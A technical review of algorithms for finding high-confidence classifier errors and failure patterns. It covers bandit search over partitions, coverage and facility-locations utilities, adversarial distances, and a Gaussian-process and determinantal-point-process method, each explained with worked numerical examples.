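A partition of 50 items has 46 left after its fourth query and 40 after its tenth, so the fourth observation then has a weight of 40/46 ≈ 0.87. This weight doesn't change while the search queries other partitions. Under discounted UCB with a factor of 0.5, it would be at most 0.016, since at least six steps have passed, and it would keep shrinking during those other queries.

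The weights turn the mean reward in the score into a weighted mean and replace nᵢ with the sum of the weights in the partition. In the partition of 50, ten queries count as about nine. Forty queries count as only 16.5, so the bonus is larger than under plain UCB. The larger bonus makes some sense, because the error rate among the ten remaining items can differ a lot from the rate in the partition as a whole. Weighting the mean is harder to justify. The algorithm draws items from a partition at random, so the order in which it finds errors is unrelated to how many are left.

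UUB also doesn't account for how many queries remain, which planning methods such as ENS use to set how much to explore. It scores each partition separately, so if DSP splits a failure pattern between two partitions, errors found in one don't raise the score of the other.

### Experiments with planted gaps

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on three text datasets and one image dataset. They created most of the confident errors themselves by removing certain kinds of items from the training data. For the image test, they recreated the white dog example by training a classifier on only black dogs and non-black cats.

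| Dataset | Cause of the confident errors | Critical class | Bandit rule with the lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 snippets of film reviews | Subgroups of negative snippets removed from training | Positive | UUB |
| 10,000 subjective and objective snippets | Subgroups removed in the same way | Objective | UUB |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Training on electronics, testing on books | Positive | Discounted UCB, factor 0.5 |
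| 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs | Only black dogs and non-black cats in training | Cat | UUB |

They set the confidence threshold at 0.65 and the budget at 20% of the pool, and averaged UUB's results over 100 runs. That threshold is low for predictions described as high-confidence, because if a classifier's scores are accurate, 35% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.65 are wrong. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) objects that the definition ignores the purpose of confidence scores. Later studies, including the one by Han and colleagues, still used 0.65.

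The first test concerned the partitions alone. The bandit can profit only if some partitions contain many more errors than others, which Lakkaraju and colleagues measured by entropy:

H = −Σ sₚ × log₂ sₚ

where sₚ is the share of all errors that lie in partition p. If one partition holds all the errors, H is 0, and if eight partitions hold equal shares, H is 3. DSP's entropy was 32 to 37% lower than that of random partitions of the same sizes. A reduction of 35% from 3 would leave 1.95, which corresponds to an even spread over about four partitions instead of eight. DSP also did better than k-means, a standard clustering method, whether k-means used the features, the confidence scores or both.

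Lakkaraju and colleagues then compared methods for choosing which partition to query. They measured regret, the reward that a search misses compared with one that always queries the partition with the highest expected reward. When all the methods used DSP's partitions, UUB had lower regret than random choice, greedy choice, plain UCB and several variants on three of the four datasets. On the Amazon reviews, discounted UCB did slightly better with a discount factor of 0.5, but its results depended heavily on that factor, and a user with a new pool wouldn't know in advance which value to choose.

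The full method also had lower regret on all four datasets than simpler ways of searching the whole pool. One of these picked items at random, and another picked the least confident predictions above the 0.65 threshold. Two more picked the items least similar to the training data, and they had higher regret than the full method even though they used information that UUB lacks.

In the image test, three of the partitions contained white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs, respectively. The search queried the chihuahuas often until none were left, and it kept querying the brown dogs. It made few queries about the white cats, which had been in the classifier's training data.

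Planted gaps may make the task easier than it is in practice. Removing one kind of item from the training data tends to produce errors that share visible features, and DSP depends on such features. The Amazon reviews are the only dataset with no subgroup removed, and on them UUB came a close second among the bandit rules.

There are few independent checks of the 2017 paper. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, report that it came without code or datasets, so they had to rebuild both. They also criticise the reward, which they say leads the bandit to return near-duplicates. Han and colleagues used UUB as a baseline on their photographs and report that their own method found more unknown unknowns. But their method relies on captions that people wrote for every test image, and the comparison doesn't count that work. Of the first 100 images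 their method selected, 55 came from the missing classes. Those classes made up 51% of the test images, so random selection might have done about as well at that stage. Han and colleagues also object that the bandit skips confident errors scattered thinly outside the partitions it favours. This matters much less to someone looking for patterns than to someone who wants every confident error.

### When the features miss the cause

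If the features don't capture what the errors have in common, DSP spreads the errors evenly over its partitions, and UUB can do no better than choosing a partition at random. In the image test, the features recorded which small patches of colour and texture a picture contained. These features suited the test because the animals missing from the training data differed in colour from those in it.

Wu and Xiao's contract questions would be harder. One asks whether a distributor must report a name that resembles a trademark but isn't on the attached list. The reporting clause looks like any other and doesn't indicate that "Trademarks" has a narrow meaning, so partitions based on the clause's wording might mix such questions with ones that the model answers correctly. A feature that recorded whether the contract defines the word elsewhere might separate them, but the searcher would have to think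 of it first.

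## Rewarding coverage and overconfidence instead of error counts, 2018 to 2020

The bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues received the same reward for every white chihuahua it found, although the first few had already shown what was wrong with the classifier. In 2018, Bansal and Weld proposed basing the reward on how much of the pool a set of errors helps to explain. Later that year, in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette objected that a search should get no credit for errors that the classifier's confidence scores had led users to expect. The two papers also contradict each other on whether coverage search beats the much simpler method of querying the least confident predictions first.

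### Three objections to counting errors

Bansal and Weld raise three objections to counting errors. First, once the radiologist has found five collapsed lungs that the classifier missed on X-rays without a chest drain, a sixth adds little information, but it counts as much as the first error of a new kind. Second, a count does not measure how well the errors show the extent of a problem. Five nearly identical X-rays of young men score the same as five that show the classifier failing on patients of every age. Third, an error on a kind of X-ray that the hospital sees once a year counts as much as an error on a kind it sees every day.

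The bandit worsens the first two problems because it keeps returning to the group with the highest error rate. On the cat and dog pictures, the first five errors from the best possible bandit policy showed three similar-looking cats, mostly tabbies near a cage. The first five from Bansal and Weld's algorithm were more varied.

### Coverage utility

Their alternative borrows an idea from the placement of sensors. A sensor gives information about its surroundings, so a second one right beside it is mostly wasted. In the same way, a discovered error is supposed to inform the user about similar items. The utility of a search is

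U = sum over all items x in the pool of c(x) × (similarity of x to the nearest discovered error)

where c(x) is the classifier's confidence in its prediction for x. The pool, as in the bandit's case, contains only confident predictions of one critical class. Similarity equals exp(−d/σ), where d is the distance between two items in the embedding and σ sets how far an error's influence reaches. It is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 with distance. Before the search finds an error, U is 0.

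Suppose the pool contains 100 X-rays without drains and 100 X-rays of children, all with a confidence of 0.9. The similarity is 0.8 within each group and 0 between the groups. The first error found among the X-rays without drains is worth about 100 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 72. A second error there might raise the similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 for half of the group, which would add only 50 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 4.5. A first error among the X-rays of children would add another 72. In a group of ten X-rays, a first error would add about 7.

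U depends heavily on σ. When σ is tiny, each error covers only itself, so U is the sum of the errors' confidence scores, which is close to a plain count. When σ is huge, the first error covers the whole pool, and later errors add nothing to U.

A more basic weakness for finding failure patterns is that the utility gives credit for covering items that the classifier gets right. A scattered error in a crowded part of the pool scores as much as a member of a real pattern in an equally crowded part, even if the classifier is right about all of the scattered error's neighbours. Querying those neighbours would reveal the difference, but the utility gives little reward for doing so, because further errors nearby add almost nothing and correct predictions add nothing. Bansal and Weld acknowledge that the utility gives no value to queries that return correct predictions, although these could help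 to find the boundary of a weak region.

### Greedy search when the errors are hidden

Even with a complete list of the errors, finding the set of 50 that covers the most would be intractable, which Bansal and Weld prove by a reduction from the set cover problem. They also prove that the utility is submodular, meaning that an item never adds more to a set than it would add to a subset of it. A new error improves the coverage of an X-ray only if it lies closer to it than the nearest error found so far, and this becomes harder as the search finds more errors. Nguyen and Garnett's logarithmic reward for active search also has diminishing returns, but it requires the targets to come in classes, whereas coverage needs only distances.

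If a submodular utility never falls as the set grows, a classic result guarantees that the greedy procedure, which always adds the item with the largest gain, reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. But the procedure requires each item's gain in advance, and an X-ray has a gain only if the classifier is wrong about it. The guarantee therefore covers an omniscient search that has every error identified from the start, which Bansal and Weld use as a benchmark.

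Their practical algorithm replaces this knowledge with an estimate φ(x) of the probability that x is an error. It queries the item with the highest product of φ(x) and the coverage that x would add if it were an error. The estimate starts from the classifier's confidence, so an X-ray with a confidence of 0.9 starts at about 0.1. (A variant that started all items at the same probability did worse on all four datasets.) The algorithm also sorts the pool into clusters, first by confidence and then by features, and after each answer it revises the estimate for the whole cluster:

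φ = (λ × starting value + errors found in the cluster) / (λ + queries made in the cluster)

The constant λ determines how slowly the estimate φ moves away from its starting value. With λ = 5, if four queries among the X-rays without drains reveal three errors, φ for that group rises from 0.1 to 3.5/9, or 0.39. If a further error in that group would add 4.5, querying it has an expected gain of 1.75. An X-ray of a child has an expected gain of 0.1 × 72 = 7.2, so the search turns to the children, although an error there is only about a quarter as likely. If the classifier is right about every child queried, φ for that group falls, and the search returns to the X-rays without drains after 16 failed queries, nearly a third of a budget of 50.

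Bansal and Weld state that this version has no worst-case guarantee, since any query may earn nothing. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) shows that a greedy policy that learns as it goes keeps the classic guarantee on average under a stronger condition, which is that the expected gain from an item never rises as more answers come in. The cluster update can violate this condition. Three errors among the X-rays without drains almost quadrupled φ for the rest of the group, which could raise the expected gain from a distant member. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) proves a weaker guarantee of 1 − exp(−γ), where γ measures how nearly the condition holds. A γ of 0.5 would give 39%. For a search of this kind, γ could be low, because adaptive search is worthwhile only when one error makes others nearby more likely, which also breaks the condition.

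### Results on coverage

Bansal and Weld rebuilt the four datasets that Lakkaraju and colleagues used and limited each test set to 5,000 items. For the pictures, online workers rated how black each animal was, and the researchers removed the black cats from the training data. The table compares the algorithm's coverage utility with that of the bandit and of the omniscient greedy search.

| Dataset | Gain over the bandit | Share of the omniscient search's utility |
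|---|---|---|
| Subjective and objective sentences | 24% | 63% |
| Film reviews | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

On average, the algorithm achieves 60.9% of the utility of the omniscient greedy search. That search may itself reach only 63% of the best possible utility, so the algorithm's share of the optimum could be as low as 38%.

The gains over the bandit are weaker evidence than they seem, because the experiment scored the bandit on an objective that Lakkaraju and colleagues did not design it for. Bansal and Weld call its lower score unsurprising for this reason. They improved the bandit slightly by having it take the item with the highest expected coverage from the cluster it had chosen, instead of a random one, but it still scored below a search that simply queried the least confident predictions. Finding out whether a user learns more about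 a classifier from the bandit or from Bansal and Weld's method would require a measure that neither is built to maximise.

### Errors that confidence scores already predict

A hospital that expects about 30 errors among 100 predictions made with 70% confidence can send those X-rays to a second reader. Maurer and Bennette argue that finding these 30 errors reveals nothing new, and that only errors beyond the expected rate point to a weakness. They measure this with the standardized discovery ratio, which they adapted from a statistic that compares deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from the patients' initial risk:

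ratio = errors found / sum of (1 − c) over all queried items

Suppose one search queries 50 X-rays that the model classified with a confidence of 0.7 and finds 15 errors. The expected number is 50 × 0.3 = 15, so the ratio of observed to expected errors is 1. Another search queries 50 X-rays classified with a confidence of 0.95 and finds 5 errors, where 2.5 were expected. Its ratio is 2, although it found only a third as many errors.

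Maurer and Bennette's search maximises a different quantity, the facility-locations utility. The name comes from the problem of placing warehouses close to customers. Their formula is

W = sum over discovered errors of log(1/(1 − c)) − average distance from an item in the pool to the nearest discovered error

The first term gives a larger reward for confident errors: 1.2 at a confidence of 0.7, 2.3 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. If the scores are accurate, finding one error at confidence c takes 1/(1 − c) queries on average, and the reward is the logarithm of that number. Maurer and Bennette chose the logarithm so that the search wouldn't use its limited budget looking for extremely rare errors. The second term favours errors spread across the pool.

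To estimate where errors are likely, the search fits a logistic regression to the features and confidence scores of the items queried so far, and refits it after every answer. Until the queries have turned up at least one error and one correct prediction, it uses 1 − c as the probability of an error. The expected reward is then (1 − c) × log(1/(1 − c)), or 0.36 at a confidence of 0.7 but only 0.05 at 0.99. Leaving distances aside, the search therefore begins with the low-confidence items it was meant to move away from. It shifts to confident predictions only when the regression indicates that the classifier is wrong about them more often than its scores imply. Maurer and Bennette acknowledge in the later conference version of their paper that this learning is relatively slow when the budget is small.

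They compared four searches on Bansal and Weld's datasets, using 1,000 random samples of 1,000 items each and 100 queries per search. The results depended largely on the confidence levels at which each classifier was overconfident. According to the paper's poster, the classifiers for the two sets of film-related text were most overconfident between 0.65 and 0.8, just above the threshold for entering the pool, and all four searches had similar ratios on those sets. The Amazon classifier was most overconfident above 0.85 and the picture classifier between 0.75 and 0.95. The facility-locations search typically had the highest ratio on the Amazon and picture datasets. Its median on the pictures was 1.2 times that of coverage search and 1.6 times that of both the bandit and the least-confident search.

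This comparison also favours its designers' own method, because the facility-locations reward and the ratio both give more weight to errors made with high confidence. The figures for the other searches are in a way more informative, because neither coverage search nor the bandit was built for this measure. They imply that coverage search had a median ratio about a third higher than the bandit's on the pictures.

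### The dispute over the least-confident baseline

Bansal and Weld report that coverage search earned more coverage utility than the least-confident search on all four datasets. Maurer and Bennette report the opposite on all four, using the same utility. They call the result surprising in the conference version of their paper. The setups differed in several ways.

| | Bansal and Weld | Maurer and Bennette |
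|---|---|---|
| Items | Test sets of up to 5,000 | 1,000 random samples of 1,000 |
| Queries | 50 in the plot that compares starting probabilities on the pictures | 100 |
| Text classifier | Logistic regression on single words | The same |
| Image classifier | Two convolutional and three linear layers | Eight convolutional and two linear layers |
| Features for distances | Single words or raw pixels, reduced to fewer dimensions | Single words or raw pixels, reduced by singular value decomposition |

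The image classifiers can't explain the reversal, because it also occurred on the three text datasets. For those, both teams used logistic regression on single words, and Maurer and Bennette took the data from Bansal and Weld's repository. The remaining possible explanations are the number of items, the budget, the distances and details of the code.

Maurer and Bennette attribute their result to the utility. It rewards errors near confident predictions, even errors made with low confidence, which are much easier to find. The formula's weights do little to counter this because they range only from 0.65 to 1, while the expected error rate falls from 35% at a confidence of 0.65 to 5% at 0.95. A search that finds several times as many errors can therefore achieve more coverage even if it isn't designed to spread them out.

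Pool size may help explain why this effect prevailed in one study and not the other. In a smaller pool, each error has fewer neighbours to cover, so the utility depends more on the number of errors found, which favours the least-confident search. A smaller σ would have the same effect, but neither paper states its value. This explanation is a guess that neither team tested.

The two teams may not have searched for the same errors. Bansal and Weld searched the pictures that the classifier had labelled as dogs. Maurer and Bennette name cats as the critical class, which could mean cats mislabelled as dogs, as in the earlier experiment, or pictures labelled as cats. Both teams released code and data, so someone could settle much of the dispute by changing one setting at a time.

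Two later comparisons are also inconclusive. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) ran 50 queries on samples of 2,000 pictures and found that both searches did well on coverage utility. In *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Dong, Zhang and Demartini (2020) counted errors on the cat and dog pictures, measuring similarity with features from a large pretrained network. Coverage search found about as many errors as the least-confident search, and both found more than the bandit. Together the four studies give no good reason to expect coverage search to do much better than a baseline that doesn't require clustering or a choice of σ.

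Software engineers who test neural networks have reached similar conclusions about this baseline. They rank test inputs so that the ones a network gets wrong come first. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) found that the simplest uncertainty scores perform about as well as a leading method, and urged researchers to compare new methods with even the most naive ones. *FAST* (2024) describes simple uncertainty scores as dominant but tries to improve them so that they reveal more high-confidence errors. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) still includes them among its 23 baselines. These papers concern how many errors a ranking finds early, not whether those errors form a pattern.

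### Predictions that are too easy to change

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti looked for a sign of overconfidence that needs no labels. An adversarial attack changes an image slightly until the classifier changes its prediction. Confident predictions usually require larger changes, but some flip after unusually small ones for their level of confidence. Bennette and colleagues suspected that in such cases the classifier relies on features that correlate with the right answer but have little to do with the object itself. They cite a classifier that confidently mistook street lights against a blue sky for traffic lights.

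Their method starts from a heavily altered version of the image that the classifier already labels differently. It then takes small random steps back towards the original while keeping the new label, which requires nothing from the classifier except its predictions. The average difference per pixel between the result and the original measures how much change was necessary. After repeating this for every image in the pool, the method fits a curve of typical change against confidence. The adversarial distance is

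adversarial distance = change needed for this image − typical change at the same confidence

If images with a confidence of 0.95 typically need a change of 10 units and one of them needs only 4, its distance is −6. The search queries the images with the lowest distances first. The annotator's answers don't affect this order, so the method doesn't learn from the errors it finds.

Bennette and colleagues tested it on three image tasks. One was the cat and dog task with black cats missing from the training data. Another used a classifier trained to tell men from women in colour photographs but tested on black and white ones, which cut its accuracy from 98% to 81%. The third used a shoe classifier that they had deliberately overfitted. Before testing, they adjusted each classifier's confidence scores to match its accuracy on separate validation data, so that the errors wouldn't just be a result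 of badly scaled scores.

Each search made 50 queries in each of 1,000 samples of 2,000 images. On the cat and dog pictures, the new search had found errors at four times the expected rate after 20 queries and at more than twice the expected rate after 50, while the other searches stayed close to the expected rate. The drop suggests that the new search picks the most suspicious images first and that its signal weakens after them. The least-confident and coverage searches found more errors in total because they chose less confident predictions. Random picking is the fairest comparison, since it drew images of about the same confidence as the new search did, and it found fewer errors.

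The first six errors on the cat and dog pictures were also similar, mostly dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which matches a training set without black cats. But people had to look at the pictures to notice this. The method scores each image separately and does not require the errors it finds to be of one kind.

The same experiments cast some doubt on Bansal and Weld's fear that a search will get stuck in one rich group of errors. All the searches, including the bandit, spread their queries about equally widely over the pool. But the measure of spread was the distance from each image to the nearest queried image, not to the nearest discovered error, so a search could score well and still find most of its errors in one place. The distances were also computed from raw pixels, which may be a poor guide to whether two errors have the same cause.

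A year later, Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, extended the method from images to any data with numerical features. They trained a neural network to imitate the classifier and used it to find which changes would overturn a prediction. In a task with recorded speech sounds, this search quickly reached a ratio near two. The facility-locations search also reached that ratio but started slowly, because its regression can't learn anything until the search finds a first error. Bennette, Dufek and colleagues suggest using adversarial distance to find the first few errors, then switching to a method that learns from them.

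A hospital would have to interpret such a ratio with care, because it would run the search once rather than 1,000 times. Suppose it queries 50 X-rays at random, all with a confidence of 0.9, and the scores are accurate. The expected number of errors is five, but about one time in eight the radiologist would find eight or more, which gives a ratio of at least 1.6.

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti point out a further limit that more queries wouldn't remove. They prove that if the expected ratio of a random sample is above one, the classifier must be right less often than it claims at some confidence level, but the proof doesn't apply to a search that chooses its items. For example, a classifier might label 1,000 X-rays with a confidence of 0.7 and get 300 wrong, so that its scores are accurate for the group as a whole. If it gets every X-ray of a child wrong and every X-ray of an adult right, a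 search that queries only children will find an error every time. The search's ratio will be 1/0.3, or about 3.3, although the classifier isn't overconfident at that level overall. It is overconfident about children, which a user looking for failure patterns would want to know.

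## A 2023 algorithm for finding connected clusters of errors

The bandit, coverage search and the facility-locations search all give credit for single errors. Nguyen and Nguyen's algorithm, presented at the 2023 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, instead looks for groups of linked errors and counts a group only if it is large enough. In each round, it estimates the chance that each unlabelled item belongs to a pattern not yet confirmed, then picks a batch that combines high estimates with variety.

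### A pattern as a group of linked errors

Earlier definitions usually required that an expert could recognise what the items in a pattern had in common. Nguyen and Nguyen object that this is subjective, since two doctors may reasonably interpret the same group of misclassified brain scans in different ways. They replace it with a rule that a program can apply:

1. Link two items if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours in the embedding.
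2. Remove every item that the classifier got right, together with its links.
3. Call each connected group of at least M remaining items a failure pattern.

In a connected group, you can get from any member to any other by following links.

The neighbour relation has to hold in both directions because every item has k nearest neighbours, however odd it is. A blurred X-ray unlike any other in the pool still has seven nearest neighbours when k is 7. But those seven probably have closer neighbours of their own, so the blurred X-ray gets no links. If one direction were enough, it would be linked to a group it doesn't resemble.

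The algorithm links neighbours before it removes the correct predictions, so these take up places in the neighbour lists. Two errors stay unlinked if seven correctly classified X-rays lie closer to one of them than the other error does. Errors therefore form a pattern only if they are dense compared with the correct predictions around them.

The definition sets no minimum error rate, so ten linked errors form a failure pattern even if the classifier is right about most of the items nearby. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, by contrast, requires a slice to have an above-average loss.

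This allows patterns that arise by chance. If errors were spread at random, the average number of other errors among an error's k neighbours would be k times the error rate. In the pool of photographs with 572 errors, where k was 7, that is about 0.7. In another of Nguyen and Nguyen's pools, k was 24 and the classifier got 26% of the items wrong, so the average is about 6. Not all of those neighbours would be mutual, but enough might be to connect ten unrelated errors. The definition does not test for this, so a user who chooses a large k should inspect the items before accepting the pattern as real.

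### What k and M change

With k = 0 there are no links. Raising k adds links and never removes any, so groups of errors can only grow or merge. Some small groups reach the threshold and become patterns, while separate patterns merge. If k is high enough, all the errors form a single pattern. Nguyen and Nguyen used values from 7 to 24 to create pools with different shares of scattered errors, so whether an error counts as scattered depends partly on k.

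There is no agreed way to choose k, the number of nearest neighbours. Nguyen and Nguyen cite *Connectivity of the mutual k-nearest-neighbor graph in clustering and outlier detection* (Brito, Chávez and colleagues, 1997) for the advice that k should be of the order of log N, where N is the number of items. The natural logarithm of 6,000 items is 8.7. *Optimal construction of k-nearest neighbor graphs for identifying noisy clusters* (Maier, Hein and von Luxburg, 2009) shows that a k of that order is enough to identify clusters with high probability in a large sample. But Maier and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the k that maximises this probability grows in proportion to N.

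Both results concern clusters of data points, meaning dense regions separated by sparse ones. Errors need not form such clusters. For example, X-rays without drains might make up one side of a single dense cloud, separated from the other X-rays only by the classifier's mistakes. A k in the hundreds could then link errors across the cloud. I would therefore be wary of applying either result directly to errors, and a smaller k seems safer for finding coherent patterns.

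M sets how much evidence the user requires. With M = 1, every error belongs to some pattern, even if it is alone in it, and the task reduces to finding errors. Raising M can only reduce the number of patterns. Nguyen and Nguyen advise choosing M so that a person looking at M items can see what they share, and they used 10 throughout. (Their supplement describes the patterns in the experiments as groups with more than M members, which would mean at least 11.)

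The user can also tighten the rule for what counts as connected. Under the standard rule, a pattern can be a long chain whose ends have little in common. The strictest alternative, completeness, requires a link between every pair of members. No item can have more than k links, so a complete group has at most k + 1 members. Five of the 15 pools had a k of 7 or 8, so with M = 10 they could not have contained any complete patterns.

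During the search, the program can only use errors that the annotator has already found. If two groups of five errors are connected only through an unlabelled eleventh error, the program counts them separately and confirms neither. Scattering queries across a pattern is therefore a slow way to confirm it, even when most of the queries find errors.

### Estimating where unconfirmed patterns lie

The estimate for each item, which Nguyen and Nguyen call its value of interest, is the probability that the item belongs to a pattern still waiting for confirmation. It comes from a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a number g for each unqueried item from the numbers recorded at similar queried ones, with an uncertainty for each prediction. A sigmoid function then converts g into a value between 0 and 1:

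value of interest = 1/(1 + exp(−g))

An error should have a value of 1 and a correct prediction a value of 0, but the sigmoid reaches these only when g is infinite. The algorithm therefore records a fixed positive number for an error and a fixed negative number for a correct prediction.

The similarity between two items is the product of two factors. The first is exp(−d²/(2h²)), where d is the distance between the items in the embedding and h is the bandwidth. The second compares their predicted labels. Labels such as "cat" and "train" have no natural distance between them, so the algorithm describes each label by the items that the classifier assigned to it. Two labels are similar if their items have similar average features and a similar covariance, which measures how the features vary together. This product reflects the assumption that an item is more likely to be an error if it resembles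 a known error and received a similar prediction. Users who doubt this can drop the second factor.

If g starts with a mean of zero everywhere, the prediction for an unlabelled item x is

mean = kᵀ K⁻¹ g

variance = 1 − kᵀ K⁻¹ k

Here g lists the recorded numbers, the vector k lists the similarities between x and the queried items, and the matrix K holds the similarities among the queried items. Each recorded number moves the mean towards itself, and it does so more strongly when its item is more similar to x. K⁻¹ keeps near-duplicates from being counted several times.

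If only one item has been queried, an item with similarity s to it has a mean of s times the recorded number and a variance of 1 − s². Suppose, for illustration, that the algorithm records 3 for an error and −3 for a correct prediction. If the queried item is an error, an X-ray with a similarity of 0.8 to it has a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 0.36.

The sigmoid is curved, so applying it to the mean doesn't give the average value exactly. Nguyen and Nguyen add a correction:

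value ≈ α + ½ × variance × α(1 − α)(1 − 2α)

where α is the sigmoid of the mean. The correction moves the estimate towards 0.5 when the prediction is uncertain, though never by as much as 0.05 with this similarity function. They also provide a fallback in case the result is negative, but that can't happen here, because the correction is negative only when α is above 0.5.

| Similarity to the queried X-ray | Value if the classifier was wrong | Value if it was right |
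|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An item far from every query has a value of 0.5, although the classifiers in Nguyen and Nguyen's pools were wrong on only 9 to 26% of the items. The values are therefore better read as a ranking than as probabilities. The high starting value is also useful because it ranks unexplored regions above the surroundings of correct predictions, so the search tends to leave areas where the classifier was right, even without a separate incentive to explore.

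### Resetting a confirmed pattern

Each error found raises the values of nearby points, so later queries go to the same area. These queries are necessary to collect evidence for a pattern, but the search would continue there long after it had enough evidence. The bandit, for example, queried the white chihuahuas until none were left.

Nguyen and Nguyen address this by deliberately recording false values. Once a group of linked errors is large enough to count as a pattern, the algorithm replaces the recorded number of every member with the number for a correct prediction. In the table, an X-ray with a similarity of 0.8 moves from the middle column to the right one, and its value falls from 0.91 to 0.09. The area around a confirmed pattern then looks like one where the classifier does well, so the search moves elsewhere.

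Unlike Nguyen and Garnett's logarithmic reward, the reset doesn't require a class for each error found or the number of classes in advance, because the links determine which errors belong together.

The drawback is that the search doesn't measure how far a pattern extends. If 200 X-rays without drains are errors, the search confirms the pattern after ten or so and then avoids the rest. A hospital that wanted to know how many patients were affected would need a second round of labelling. The reset can also hide a different pattern right beside the first, because it lowers the values of all nearby items, whatever the cause of their errors.

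Another weakness is that the values hardly reflect how close a pattern is to confirmation. For example, if nine linked errors all have a similarity of 0.8 to one another and to an unlabelled X-ray, the X-ray's value is 0.94 with the same recorded numbers as before, compared with 0.91 beside a single error. A tenth linked error would confirm the first pattern, while a second error beside the single one would leave eight still to find. The algorithm therefore gives almost no priority to patterns that are nearly confirmed. It also does not initially distinguish a scattered error from the first member of a pattern. The values around a scattered error fall only after further queries nearby.

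### Choosing a batch with a determinant

Picking the 25 items with the highest values could put the whole batch around one scattered error. To avoid this, Nguyen and Nguyen use a determinantal point process. *Determinantal Point Processes for Machine Learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) describes this as a model in which including one item makes similar items less likely to be included.

The model needs a matrix L with one row and one column per item. The probability of a set is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that belongs to the set. For two items a and b, this is

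L_aa × L_bb − (L_ab)²

The entries L_aa and L_bb measure how desirable each item is by itself, and L_ab measures how similar the two are. In *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012), Kulesza and Taskar represent each item as an arrow whose length is its quality, with similar items pointing in similar directions. The determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram formed by two arrows, or the squared volume for larger sets. It is largest when the arrows are long and point in different directions.

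Nguyen and Nguyen build the matrix as a weighted sum:

L = ϑS + (1 − ϑ)P

S holds the similarities between items. P has the values of interest on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The user chooses the weight ϑ, which lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the search can pick two of three X-rays and hasn't queried anything yet. X-rays a and b have a similarity of 0.9, and c has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. For simple arithmetic, the values of interest are 0.8 for a and b and 0.3 for c. At ϑ = 0.75, the diagonal entries for a and b are each 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95, and the entry for c is 0.825. The off-diagonal entry for a and b is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, so the determinant for that pair is 0.95² − 0.675² = 0.45. For a and c, the determinant is 0.95 × 0.825 − 0.075² = 0.78.

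| ϑ | Determinant for a and b | Determinant for a and c | Pair chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.24 | a and b |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.40 | a and b |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.58 | a and b |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.78 | a and c |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.99 | a and c |

(The pair b and c always scores the same as a and c.) The choice changes at a ϑ of about 0.52.

At ϑ = 0, the search is purely exploitative. The off-diagonal entries are zero, so the determinant is the product of the values of interest, and the best batch consists of the items with the highest values. At ϑ = 1, the search is purely explorative and chooses the same items regardless of the annotator's earlier labels.

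After each round, the algorithm recalculates S for the unlabelled items, conditional on those the annotator has already labelled. For example, once the annotator has labelled one X-ray, the diagonal entry in S for another X-ray falls from 1 to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 if their similarity is 0.9, but only to 0.99 if it is 0.1. These entries are also the variances that the Gaussian process would give if it used only the features. In effect, the exploration part of L favours items the model is uncertain about, as well as items that differ from one another.

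The earlier X-ray with a similarity of 0.8 to a known error has a value of interest of 0.91 and a diagonal entry in S of 0.36. An X-ray far from all queries has values of 0.5 and 1 respectively. If the search could choose only one of them, it would take the unexplored one at any ϑ above about 0.39, so a weight of 0.5 does not mean that half the queries explore. The balance also depends on the numbers recorded for errors and correct predictions, so a good ϑ in one setup may not suit another. The weight stays the same throughout the search, whereas the planning method ENS explores less as the budget runs down.

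Adding S and P is unusual. In the standard form that Kulesza and Taskar use, each similarity is multiplied by the qualities of both items. The determinant is then the product of the squared qualities and the determinant of the similarity matrix, so it is zero for any two identical items, whatever their quality. That suits their task of summarising news articles, where a summary should not repeat a sentence. With squared qualities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 in the example, the pair a and b would score 0.12, and the pair a and c would score 0.24.

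A search for failure patterns sometimes needs near-duplicates, because they confirm a pattern. Adding the matrices allows for them. Even if a and b were identical, they would still score 0.66 at ϑ = 0.25, higher than a and c. This seems to me a real advantage, though Nguyen and Nguyen don't give it as their reason for adding the matrices.

### Finding a good batch quickly

There are about 10⁶⁹ ways to choose 25 items out of 6,000, and finding the set with the largest determinant is NP-hard, so the algorithm builds the batch greedily. It starts with the item that has the largest diagonal entry, then repeatedly adds the item that gives the largest determinant.

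In the example with ϑ = 0.75, a and b tie for first place, so suppose the algorithm takes a. The factor for each remaining item is its diagonal entry minus the part that a already accounts for:

b: 0.95 − 0.675²/0.95 = 0.47

c: 0.825 − 0.075²/0.95 = 0.82

It adds c, and 0.95 × 0.82 gives the determinant of 0.78 found above.

In *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017) showed how to update these factors after each pick instead of recalculating every determinant. In their tests on pools of up to 6,000 items, this was about 100 times faster than an earlier exact version of the greedy procedure. Picking a batch of 25 from 6,000 items takes on the order of 25² × 6,000 steps, or a few million. The matrix inversions elsewhere in each round take longer, since their time can grow with the cube of the pool size.

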